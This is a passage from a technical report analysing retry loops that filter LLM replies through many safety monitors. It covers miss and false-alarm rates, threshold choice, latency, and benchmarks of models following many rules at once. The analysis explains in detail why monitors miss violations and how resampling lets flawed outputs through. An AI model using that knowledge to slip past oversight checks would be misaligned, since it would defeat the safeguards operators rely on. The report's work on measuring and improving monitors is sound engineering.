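Cutting the monitors' false positive rate to a tenth reduces attempts by 10 on average but barely changes how many violations get through. Cutting their miss rate to a tenth greatly reduces the violations that get through, but slightly increases retries because the loop now discards drafts it would have delivered. Making the generator break rules a tenth as often reduces both attempts and delivered violations, but it can't bring the mean below 2.7 attempts unless the false positive rate also falls.

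As with perfect monitors, a cap on attempts doesn't change the mix of accepted outputs for a given request. Iyengar proves that the chance of delivering a correct answer is the chance that any answer is accepted multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the worked example, five attempts produce an accepted draft for only 26% of requests. After rounding, 22% of requests get a compliant reply, 5% get one that breaks a rule and 74% get a refusal. If the system instead sent the last draft when it ran out of attempts, about 72% of all requests would get a reply that breaks a rule.

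### Checking the same condition more than once

One way to reduce misses is to check each rule several times. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what this costs for a task made up of n steps, where each step must be correct before the next begins. At each step, the model proposes a candidate and a verifier checks it t times. The system accepts the candidate only if all t checks do, and otherwise it generates another. Their Theorem 5 starts from two probabilities, given here with r and m in place of their symbols:

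a = (1 − ε)(1 − r)ᵗ, the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted

b = εmᵗ, the chance that an attempt is wrong and accepted

The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is q = b/(a + b), and the mean number of attempts is 1/(a + b). If one check takes c times as much compute as one generation, the expected compute for an accepted step is (1 + tc)/(a + b), in units of one generation. The probability that the whole chain contains an error is at most nq. If the rates are the same at every step, this probability is exactly 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the total compute is n times that of one step.

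The theorem assumes that attempts are independent, that r and m do not depend on the candidate's content, and that the t checks are independent given whether the candidate is correct. It also assumes that the system runs all t checks every time, although stopping at the first rejection would change only the amount of checking.

Under these assumptions, each additional check multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is wrong by m/(1 − r), so more checks help whenever m is below 1 − r. With the rates from the worked example, one check leaves 0.21% of accepted candidates wrong, two leave 0.021% and three leave 0.0021%. The mean number of attempts rises only from 1.03 to 1.04 and then 1.05.

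Accepted outputs become less reliable as separate constraints are added, whereas more checks of a single condition make them more reliable. In the theorem, all t checks test the same condition, so a wrong candidate has to pass all of them. A reply that gives medical advice only has to get past the medical-advice monitor, because the monitors for insults and competitors' names don't test for it. The number of retries also grows more slowly in the chain, which repeats only the step that failed.

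Suppose each of the 100 constraints gets two independent checks, and a draft must pass both. The share of accepted outputs that violate a constraint falls from 19% to 2%, but the mean number of attempts rises from 17 to 55 because any of 200 checks can now wrongly reject a good draft. If the system instead rejects a draft only when both checks for the same constraint flag it, the mean falls to about 5 attempts, but 32% of accepted outputs violate a constraint.

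Zhao and colleagues also prove a more general version that doesn't need independence between checks. As long as attempts are independent, a can be any probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b any probability that it is wrong and accepted. If "correct" means satisfying all k constraints, the formula for k monitors is a special case. The general version also shows why repeating a check may not help. Suppose a monitor always misses violations worded in a certain way, and these make up 10% of all violations. Running it again catches nothing new, so b stays at 10% of ε however many times the system repeats the check.

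Language models used as judges do share mistakes like this. Iyengar tested eight such judges on answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. On average, a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. Taking the majority of nine randomly chosen verdicts raised these figures to 53.4% and 95.5%, and the accuracy of the final answers barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The theorem requires unanimity rather than a majority, but both methods depend on the judges making different mistakes.

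The error rate may also vary between attempts. When Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, and a statistical model with a single error rate didn't fit the data.

### Correcting for many tests

Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests at once, because a few will give false alarms by chance. Their standard remedy is to make each test less likely to give one. The Bonferroni correction limits the share of good outputs wrongly rejected to at most α by allowing each of k monitors a false positive rate of α/k. This works even if the monitors' errors are related, because the overall rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. If the errors are independent, the Šidák correction gives the exact rate for each monitor, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For an overall limit of 1% with 100 monitors,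 both corrections give a rate of about 0.01% per monitor.

Lowering a monitor's false positive rate makes it catch fewer violations. Many monitors give each output a score and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of compliant and violating outputs both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and violating outputs score three standard deviations higher on average. To wrongly reject 1% of compliant outputs, the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the compliant mean, and the monitor catches 75% of violations. To wrongly reject only 0.01%, the developer has to set the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the compliant mean, which is higher than the average violating score, and the monitor catches only 24% of violations.

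The next table puts these monitors into the loop, with 100 independent constraints and a violation rate of 2%.

| False positive rate per monitor | Violations caught | Mean attempts | Accepted outputs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 1,055 | 17% |
| 1% | 75% | 12 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 2.8 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 1.6 | 79% |

Without any filter, 87% of outputs would break a rule, so after the full correction the 100 monitors achieve very little. But the threshold that catches 91% of violations requires more than a thousand attempts. No threshold gives both an acceptable violation rate and an acceptable number of attempts, so the developer needs better monitors or a generator that breaks fewer rules. To catch 75% of violations at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a monitor would have to separate violating outputs from compliant ones by 4.4 standard deviations instead of three.

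A system that retries may not need the full correction, which is meant for cases where a single false alarm decides the outcome. If a false positive varies between drafts, the system only has to try again. With a perfect generator and a false positive rate of 0.1% per monitor, it would need 1.1 attempts on average. The full correction makes more sense for false positives tied to the prompt, which retries can't fix.

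Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run it on about 30,000 compliant outputs with no rejections, then repeat the test for each of the other 99 monitors.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) studies how to choose thresholds from data so that false alarms stay below a set limit. It tests three methods designed to guarantee this with high probability, using step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Two stayed within the limit throughout, and the third exceeded it only on a Mistral model, at limits of 5% and 10%. The tests cover one kind of error rather than many separate rules, so a developer with 100 monitors would still have to decide how to divide the overall limit among them.

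### Why more attempts don't remove misses

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, made the best-known argument that resampling can't make up for an unreliable checker. They call a wrong answer that passes the check a "false positive", because they count passing as the positive result, but in this report's terms it is a miss. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but an accepted answer to a given problem is equally likely to be wrong whether it came on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Even with unlimited computing power, accuracy can't rise above the share of accepted answers that are correct.

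They tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used each task's original tests as the monitor and a much more thorough set to determine whether a program was correct. The researchers used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They dropped tasks where the original tests rejected programs that passed the thorough tests, so the monitor had no false positives in this report's sense, only misses.

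Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For several models, accepted programs were less accurate than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling would let these models catch up. Poor tests for some tasks caused much of this. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks, at least one in ten programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

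Late acceptances were also less reliable than early ones. For a single problem, every accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong, but across many problems, the easy ones pass early and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Unlimited attempts would raise accuracy from 56% to only 72%, but to 100% if the tests were perfect.

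Whether to keep trying therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt in this model is barely worthwhile and a third is not. The researchers also ran experiments with real programs, in which they treated computing power as free and assumed a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. The best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When wrong answers were harmful enough, it was best not to try at all. For some models, however, answers accepted on later attempts became unreliable much more slowly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

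By the same reasoning, a draft at the pharmacy that passes on the tenth attempt should be more likely than one that passes on the first to answer a question about doses, and so to contain advice that the monitor missed. Capping the number of attempts limits this risk as well as the compute, but a company can't use the numbers from programming to decide where to set the cap, because tests of code check one condition and their misses come from inputs that nobody thought to test.

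Later work found the same limit in mathematical reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions that reached the right final answer for errors in the reasoning. Flawed solutions persisted across models, difficulty levels and sampling methods, and generating more solutions didn't reduce the problem. A check of the final answer can't detect bad reasoning, so it passes flawed solutions however many times the model tries.

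Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to share a fixed number of attempts among many problems, and found that concentrating on problems likely to be solved could raise the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. This kind of gain survived when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so wrong answers can make up much of the accepted set even if the checker accepts only a small fraction of them. If 5% of attempts are correct and the checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

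Iyengar repeated the HumanEval+ analysis with 17 models but measured the miss rate m, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has a miss rate of 1.5%, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and has a miss rate of 31%, only about 3% are. If safety monitors also miss a larger share of violations when a model makes fewer of them, training a model to break rules less often would reduce the number of missed violations by less than the formulas suggest, because the formulas hold m constant as ε falls.

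For monitors that produce a score, part of this effect comes from the threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models treated wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 passed the large version's wrong answers more often than the small version's. When each version had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. A developer who changes the generator should therefore remeasure the monitors' error rates and reset their thresholds.

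Adjusting a monitor's threshold can also change the limit on accuracy. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) analyses a loop that resamples until an answer scores high enough. For a single question, the loop's accuracy and average number of attempts depend only on how often the generator is right and on the monitor's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers the monitor passes against the share of wrong answers it passes, at every threshold. If the curve gets steadily less steep as it rises, a stricter threshold always makes accepted answers more accurate and requires more attempts. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) shows how to correct a monitor whose curve lacks this shape.

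The highest accuracy the answers can reach depends on how the monitor performs at its strictest thresholds, where it passes almost nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that this performance can't be predicted from results at lenient thresholds. Two monitors can perform identically when the loop makes few attempts, yet one may approach perfect accuracy as the threshold gets stricter while the other stops improving. A developer who wants to rely on a strict monitor has to test it at the strict threshold, with as many attempts as that threshold requires.

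## Delay and checking cost with many monitors

Each attempt takes as long as writing the draft plus checking it. The checking time depends on whether the monitors run one after another or all at once, and on whether the system stops at the first rejection.

### Monitors in sequence and in parallel

Suppose monitor i takes time tᵢ and rejects a draft with probability qᵢ, rightly or wrongly. If the system runs all k monitors one after another, their times add up:

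time in sequence = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ

If it runs them all at once, each on its own hardware, the draft waits only for the slowest:

time in parallel = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Both arrangements use the same compute. A system that runs its monitors in sequence can save some of it by stopping at the first rejection. It then needs the second monitor only if the first passes the draft, the third only if the first two do, and so on. If rejections are independent, then

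mean time with early stopping = t₁ + (1 − q₁)t₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)t₃ + …

Early stopping saves no checks on accepted drafts, which must pass every monitor, so it saves many checks only when the system discards many drafts. With 100 monitors that each reject 2% of drafts, resampling until a draft passes takes 754 checks on average without early stopping and 327 with it. If each monitor rejects 0.1%, the averages are 111 without early stopping and 105 with it.

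### Which monitor to run first

With early stopping, the order of the monitors matters. Take two neighbouring monitors, A and B. Running A first takes t_A + (1 − q_A)t_B on average, and running B first takes t_B + (1 − q_B)t_A. A should go first if

t_A/q_A < t_B/q_B

Swapping A and B doesn't affect any other monitor, because later ones run only if both pass the draft. The best order therefore sorts all the monitors by time divided by rejection probability, lowest first.

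The same rule speeds up database searches that apply several conditions to each record. Hellerstein and Stonebraker's *Predicate Migration* (1993) states it in an equivalent form and credits the proof to W. E. Smith's work on job scheduling. One search in the paper looked for satellite maps from a particular week that showed more than 1% snow cover. Measuring snow cover required slow image analysis, so checking the dates first cut the search from about 20 minutes to about 3 seconds.

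At the pharmacy, three monitors might perform as follows on drafts that answer questions about medicines:

| Monitor | Time | Drafts rejected | Time ÷ rejection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list of competitors' names | 1 ms | 1% | 100 ms |
| Medical advice | 400 ms | 40% | 1,000 ms |
| Privacy | 100 ms | 5% | 2,000 ms |

The table lists the monitors in the best order, which takes 456 ms per draft on average. Running the quickest monitors first would put privacy ahead of medical advice and take 476 ms. Running all three in sequence without early stopping takes 501 ms. If all three start together and the system cancels the rest at the first rejection, the average wait falls to 381 ms, which is 75 ms less than in the best order. The monitors then use 481 ms of compute in total, about 5% more than in the best order.

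The best order depends on what customers ask. On questions about parcels, the medical-advice monitor might reject only 1% of drafts. Its ratio would then be 40,000 ms, so it should run last.

The sorting rule can fail when rejections overlap. Kastrati and Moerkotte, in *Optimization of Conjunctive Predicates for Main Memory Column Stores*, give the example of a search for cars with the make Honda and the model Accord. Once the search has kept only Accords, checking the make removes nothing, because only Honda makes Accords. Similarly, a monitor for statements about doses will reject very few drafts that have already passed the medical-advice monitor, even if it would reject many on its own.

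Kastrati and Moerkotte's method finds the best order without assuming that conditions are independent or that each takes a fixed time to run, but its own running time grows in proportion to n · 2ⁿ for n conditions. That is manageable for ten monitors but impossible in practice for 100. A developer with a long list could instead choose each monitor in turn by its ratio on the drafts that the earlier ones passed. This requires data from running every monitor on every draft in a sample, even after one monitor has rejected the draft.

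### Slow outliers

When checks run in parallel, a draft has to wait for the slowest one, which may be slow perhaps because its server is busy. If each of 100 checks is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, 63% of drafts wait for at least one slow check, by the same calculation as for false positives. Keeping delayed drafts to 1% would require each check to be slow only about once in 10,000 runs.

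Retries make it more likely that a request will involve a slow check. With 100 constraints and a violation rate of 2% per constraint, a request takes 7.5 attempts on average. If every attempt ran all its checks to the end, 93% of requests would involve at least one slow check.

If one overloaded machine slows all 100 checks at the same time, though, only 1% of drafts wait. When the delays come from separate servers, the system can send a second copy of a late check to another server and use whichever verdict arrives first. The second copy doesn't help if the check is slow because the draft is long.

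A time limit on each check also shortens the wait, but it turns delays into errors. If the system counts late checks as rejections and each monitor is late 1% of the time, each monitor's false positive rate rises by about one percentage point, and 63% of good drafts fail because of lateness alone. If the system counts late checks as passes, the miss rate rises by up to one percentage point instead.

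### How long real checks take

Checks that only match patterns in text are very fast. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed a privacy filter that looks for things like passwords and bank account numbers. Over 10,000 runs on a single thread, with a stand-in for the language model, the filter took about 0.24 ms on average, and 99% of runs took less than about 0.4 ms. A hundred such filters in sequence would take about 24 ms, too little for a customer to notice. The researchers, who work for a Huawei company, were measuring their own system, and they acknowledge that its patterns miss some wordings.

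Language-model monitors take much longer. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compared their earlier monitor, which writes out arguments for and against a prompt being safe, with a new one that does similar reasoning internally. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the older monitor took 9.4 seconds to reach a verdict and the new one 0.07 seconds. The two were about equally accurate on the same test set.

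Their results also show how long parallel checks take when they share hardware. In batches of 50, the new monitor took 0.025 seconds per prompt, or about 1.2 seconds per batch. At that rate, 100 checks on one GPU would take about 2.5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds if run one at a time. Matching the 0.07 seconds of a single check would require 100 separate GPUs. The older monitor would need almost a minute for 100 checks, even in batches. These timings are for users' prompts, and long replies would take longer to check.

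NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports how delay changed as the company added its own guardrails to a chatbot that answers questions about a business. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and two of the guardrails used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. NVIDIA tested 215 interactions. A language model judged the results, and people checked some of them. NVIDIA doesn't specify the hardware.

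| Guardrails | Mean delay | 95th percentile | Tokens per second | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| Also jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| Also topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.7 | 98.9% |

Even without guardrails, the chatbot handled 75% of violations correctly by following its instructions. Content moderation, which checks both the user's message and the reply, added 0.38 seconds. Jailbreak detection, which looks for attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and topic control each added less than 0.1 seconds. NVIDIA concludes that further guardrails add little delay, but jailbreak detection and topic control read only the user's message, so the results don't show how much delay several output checks would add. The results also don't include retries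 or a false positive rate.

Topic control raised the mean delay by 0.08 seconds but the 95th percentile by 0.21 seconds. This pattern is consistent with slow outliers, although the slowest 5% of this test is only about 11 interactions.

Decision models, a newer kind of monitor, may make long lists of checks affordable. They return a choice or a probability without writing text, and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, describes them as a low-cost alternative to language models used as judges. The startup TypeSafe launched one called Jev in September 2026 and advertised it as 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper than leading language models. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, points out that TypeSafe's launch tests measured agreement with other models, not correctness. In paddo's own trial, Jev judged 9,081 doubtful product matches in 13 minutes for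 32 cents.

Product matching is easier to verify than safety monitoring. The software company Red Hat addressed safety directly in October 2026 with *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev models with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat's staff ran the comparison, so it is also a vendor's test of its own product.

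Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), a small website's own test of 534 general decisions, gives a rough idea of the cost. It lists the price of 1,000 decisions as $0.04 for Jev, $0.24 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.59 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At those prices, the 327 checks per accepted draft in the earlier example would cost about 1.3 cents with Jev, 8 cents with Luna and 19 cents with DeepSeek. Jev scored 90 for intelligence on the site's scale, compared with 97 for Luna and 96 for DeepSeek, and the savings would shrink if its extra mistakes caused more retries.

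### How retries lengthen the longest waits

If every prompt has the same acceptance probability s, the 95th percentile is the smallest number of attempts n that brings the residual failure, (1 − s)ⁿ, down to 5%:

95th percentile = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − s), rounded up

When s is small, this is about three times the mean. The table gives the number of attempts with 100 constraints and perfect monitors.

| Violation rate ε | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
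|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 7.5 | 22 | 33 |
| 1% | 2 | 2.7 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |

If writing a draft takes 2 seconds and checking it takes half a second, one customer in 20 waits more than 50 seconds at a violation rate of 2%, and more than 15 seconds at 1%. Halving the violation rate shortens the slowest requests more than any likely increase in monitor speed would, because even with instant checks, writing 22 drafts at the 2% rate would take 44 seconds.

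Differences between prompts lengthen the tail further. In the invented service from earlier, each attempt has a 90% chance of passing for 80% of prompts and a 5% chance for the rest. Most customers get an answer on the first attempt, but the 95th percentile is 28 attempts. Calculating it from the average acceptance probability would give three attempts.

A cap on attempts limits the wait, but customers who get no answer wait the longest, because the system refuses only after using every attempt.

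### Drawing several drafts at once

The system can shorten the wait by generating several drafts in each round and checking them together. A round of b drafts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵇ. The next table shows the effect with 100 constraints and a violation rate of 2%.

| Drafts per round | Mean rounds | 95th percentile of rounds | Mean drafts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 22 | 7.5 |
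| 2 | 4.0 | 11 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3 | 13.2 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 1 | 23.0 |

Generating two drafts at a time nearly halves the wait and produces only about 7% more drafts, because only the extra ones in the final round are wasted. Larger rounds waste more. With 22 drafts at a time, 95% of requests finish in one round, but the system generates three times as many drafts as it would one by one and has to run up to 2,200 checks at once.

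A round of drafts takes longer than a single attempt if the system waits for the longest draft, or if the drafts slow each other down by sharing hardware. Delivering the first acceptable draft to finish reduces the wait but makes short replies more likely. Choosing at random among the round's acceptable drafts keeps their relative probabilities the same as in one-by-one resampling.

When most prompts are easy, it makes sense to start with one draft and generate several more only if it fails. In the invented service, generating one draft, then ten at once if it fails, would use 3.7 drafts per request on average and take at most two rounds. Making up to 11 attempts one at a time would use 2.6 drafts on average. Both methods would leave 11% of requests unanswered.

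### Streaming and checking in chunks

Checks on the user's message can run before or alongside the main model, but output checks may force the system to hold text back (*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA). At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes 6 seconds to write. With streaming, the user can start reading almost at once. If the system holds the whole reply until it has passed half a second of checks, the user waits 6.5 seconds to see any text, even when the first draft is fine.

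Checking the reply in chunks restores part of the benefit. With chunks of 50 tokens, the first text appears after 1.5 seconds. The monitors can check each chunk while the model writes the next, so the reply still finishes at 6.5 seconds unless a slow check delays it. But each monitor now runs six times, and if it rereads the whole reply so far each time, it reads a total of 1,050 tokens instead of 300.

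More checks also mean more chances of a false positive. If each of the pharmacy's five monitors wrongly rejected 1% of chunks, independently, 26% of good six-chunk replies would be rejected at least once, compared with 5% if each monitor checked the whole reply once. The real increase should be smaller, because a monitor that accepts the first half of a reply will probably accept it again on rereading.

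If the system releases a reply in chunks and rejects a later one, it can only stop with an apology or write a new continuation, because the customer has already read the opening. Rewriting only the continuation saves compute but changes which replies customers receive. Suppose half of all drafts start with a risky opening, which leads to a compliant reply 10% of the time, and half start with a safer one, which does so 90% of the time. Resampling whole drafts until one passes puts the risky opening in 10% of delivered replies, while keeping the opening and retrying only the continuation puts it in half of them. Customers who get the risky opening also wait through ten continuations on average. Violations that depend on the whole reply may become apparent only after most of the text is on the screen.

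A system can also check each draft in chunks but wait until the end to show the customer anything, instead of streaming the reply. It can then abandon a draft as soon as a violation appears and start again from the original prompt. If the first violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the draft, this saves nearly half the time spent writing rejected drafts. If the monitors are perfect and later text can't undo a violation, the customer gets the same mix of replies as when the system checks only finished drafts.

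## Experiments on models given many constraints at once

The formulas so far assume a known violation rate ε. To use them, a developer needs to know how often models break rules when many apply at once, whether adding rules raises ε, and how much a retry helps. Researchers have measured all three, mostly with format and wording rules that a short program can check, so joint compliance in their tests is close to s.

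### Up to twelve rules in one response

The most detailed measurements come from the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that Mariya Vasileva presented in August 2026 in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Each prompt combines a short writing task with 1 to 12 rules. One four-rule prompt is for an essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software draws the rules at random from 36 types and discards contradictory combinations, which make up about 98% of those with 12 rules. Fifteen models each answered about 4,500 prompts, for a total of 369,753 rule checks.

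With one rule, the models complied 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they satisfied any single rule 40.7% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. With twelve, the figures were 29% and 1.4%. Vasileva fits a curve to each measure:

share of single rules satisfied = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

joint compliance = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

In the first curve, each added rule reduces how often the model follows every rule to 92.2% of the previous rate. Fitted on prompts with up to eight rules, this curve predicted the results for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. In the second curve, each added rule cuts joint compliance by nearly a third.

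Models differed widely. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98% of individual rules when given one at a time and 80% when given eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from 81% to 12%. The rate of satisfying all rules at once fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at three or fewer for the other twelve models.

Success rates varied just as much between rules. When given eight or more rules at once, models avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time but hit an exact character count only 4.5% of the time. As rules were added, performance generally fell most on rules that require keeping track of something through the whole text, such as word counts and sentence lengths. It fell much less on rules that a single decision can satisfy, such as including a required word.

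Some of the decline came from the test's limit on output length. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can use them up before it finishes its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. A higher limit also let DeepSeek V4 Pro handle two more rules before its joint compliance fell below half.

### Were the failures really independent?

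Vasileva concludes that failures were nearly independent across rules. Under simple independence, joint compliance at eight rules would be 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The observed 5.7% is about 70 times higher. If every response had the same chance of passing, getting one that passed would take an average of about 18 attempts at the observed rate, instead of about 1,250.

Averaging over unequal models explains part of the gap. Suppose half the models satisfy each rule 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The average compliance rate per rule is 41%, but the strong half satisfies eight independent rules together 17% of the time, so joint compliance averaged over all the models is about 8%. The same calculation with the 15 models' actual rates at eight rules gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

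Unequal rules can have the same effect, but only if easy rules tend to appear together. If half the prompts contained eight rules with 80% compliance each and the other half contained eight with 2%, joint compliance would again be about 8%. If every prompt contained four of each, it would be almost zero. These two effects cancel out when rules are drawn at random, so unequal rules would widen the gap only if the compatibility filter grouped rules of similar difficulty. There is little sign of this in long lists, since by nine to twelve rules, compliance had fallen to about 1.5% for both the easiest and hardest thirds of prompts.

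The claim that the rules are nearly independent rests on correlations within models. Vasileva calculated the correlation between the outcomes of each pair of rules, separately for each model and number of rules, and then took the median across models. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rules always pass or fail together. The mean over 601 pairs was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The few high values, around 0.5, were for rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails to spell out a word with its sentences' first letters.

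So for a typical pair of rules and a typical model, failing one rule barely helps predict failure on the other. But eight rules form 28 pairs, so even small correlations can have a large combined effect. If some prompts are harder for all rules at once, giving every pair a correlation of 0.067, and this difficulty follows a Beta distribution, joint compliance at eight rules is 0.5% instead of 0.08%. Also accounting for differences between models raises it to 2.7%.

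Half of the observed 5.7% is still unexplained. One possible explanation is that some models tended to break many rules in the same response, which the median doesn't reflect. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags in only 47% of responses. In the others, the program also checked the model's reasoning, so many rules failed together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal usually breaks several rules at once.

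Vasileva also compared joint compliance with the product of the individual rules' pass rates. Joint compliance was higher by 26 percentage points at one rule, about 4 at eight and 1 at twelve. The gap at one rule can't come from dependence between rules. It probably arises because the pass rates are averaged over prompts with up to twelve rules, and models follow a rule less often when the prompt contains others. At twelve rules, joint compliance was 1.4% and the product was about 0.4%. The paper treats this one-point gap as approximate independence, but the product is less than a third of the true value. If the product is used to estimate the number of retries, the error depends on that ratio, not on the difference in points.

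### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva then tried three ways of improving joint compliance, each on three models.

The first was to tell the model to plan its response before writing. Compliance fell just as fast as in a control with the same token allowance. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse, with compliance falling below half at seven rules instead of eight. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both followed the planning instruction every time, so the result isn't due to their ignoring it.

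The second was self-correction, in which the model is shown its own response and asked to check and revise it. This is like re-asking, except that the model has to find the violations itself. Joint compliance rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough because some second passes produced no response.

The third was best-of-5, in which the model makes five attempts and succeeds if any of them satisfies every rule. This is filter-and-resample with perfect monitors and a cap of five attempts. The largest gains in joint compliance were 22 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick. If attempts were independent, the gains would have been 53, 54 and 51 points. Self-correction and best-of-5 each let models handle at most one or two more rules before joint compliance fell below half.

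The five responses to a prompt were almost always worded differently, but they tended to fail together. Within a single response, however, failures of different rules were only weakly correlated.

If each attempt passes a third of the time, at least one of five independent attempts passes 87% of the time. This gain of about 53 points is the largest that five independent attempts can produce. A gain of 22 points from the same starting point would reach only 55%. This could happen if 44% of prompts never passed and the rest passed 60% of the time on each attempt. A loop capped at five attempts would then need an average of 5.6 attempts per delivered response, almost twice the 3.0 it would need if every prompt were equally hard. The experiment doesn't show whether the real failures divide so sharply.

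### Does each added rule raise the violation rate?

In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, ε rose from 29% with one rule to 59% with eight. If that increase is typical, a developer who measures ε with a few rules and later adds others will need far more retries than the product law predicts.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found no such rise. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, spreads one to three format rules across a conversation with four to ten user turns and checks only the final response. Across 14 models, average joint compliance fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual rules satisfied was 33%, 40% and 38%. The models also didn't seem to forget earlier rules, since they followed rules from the opening message as often as those given just before the end.

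An earlier benchmark, ManyIFEval, suggests that how much ε rises as rules are added depends on the model. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave each of 216 writing tasks between one and ten compatible rules, so the task stayed the same as rules were added. From one rule to ten, ε rose from 6% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 45% for the small model Gemma 2 2B, but only from 5% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

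The table compares the three benchmarks. The last row covers a second set of tasks by Xu and colleagues, with rules about meaning instead of format.

| Test | Number of rules | Single rules satisfied | All rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva, 15 models | 1 → 12 | 71% → 29% | 71% → 1.4% |
| Harada and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 1 → 10 | 80% → 55% | 80% → 0% |
| Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 → 10 | 94% → 85% | 94% → 21% |
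| Harada and colleagues, o3-mini (high effort) | 1 → 10 | 100% → 98% | 100% → 78% |
| Xu and colleagues, format rules, 14 models | 1 → 3 | 33% → 38% | 33% → 12.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, semantic rules, 14 models | 1–3 → 15–20 | 87% → 84% | 76% → 28% |

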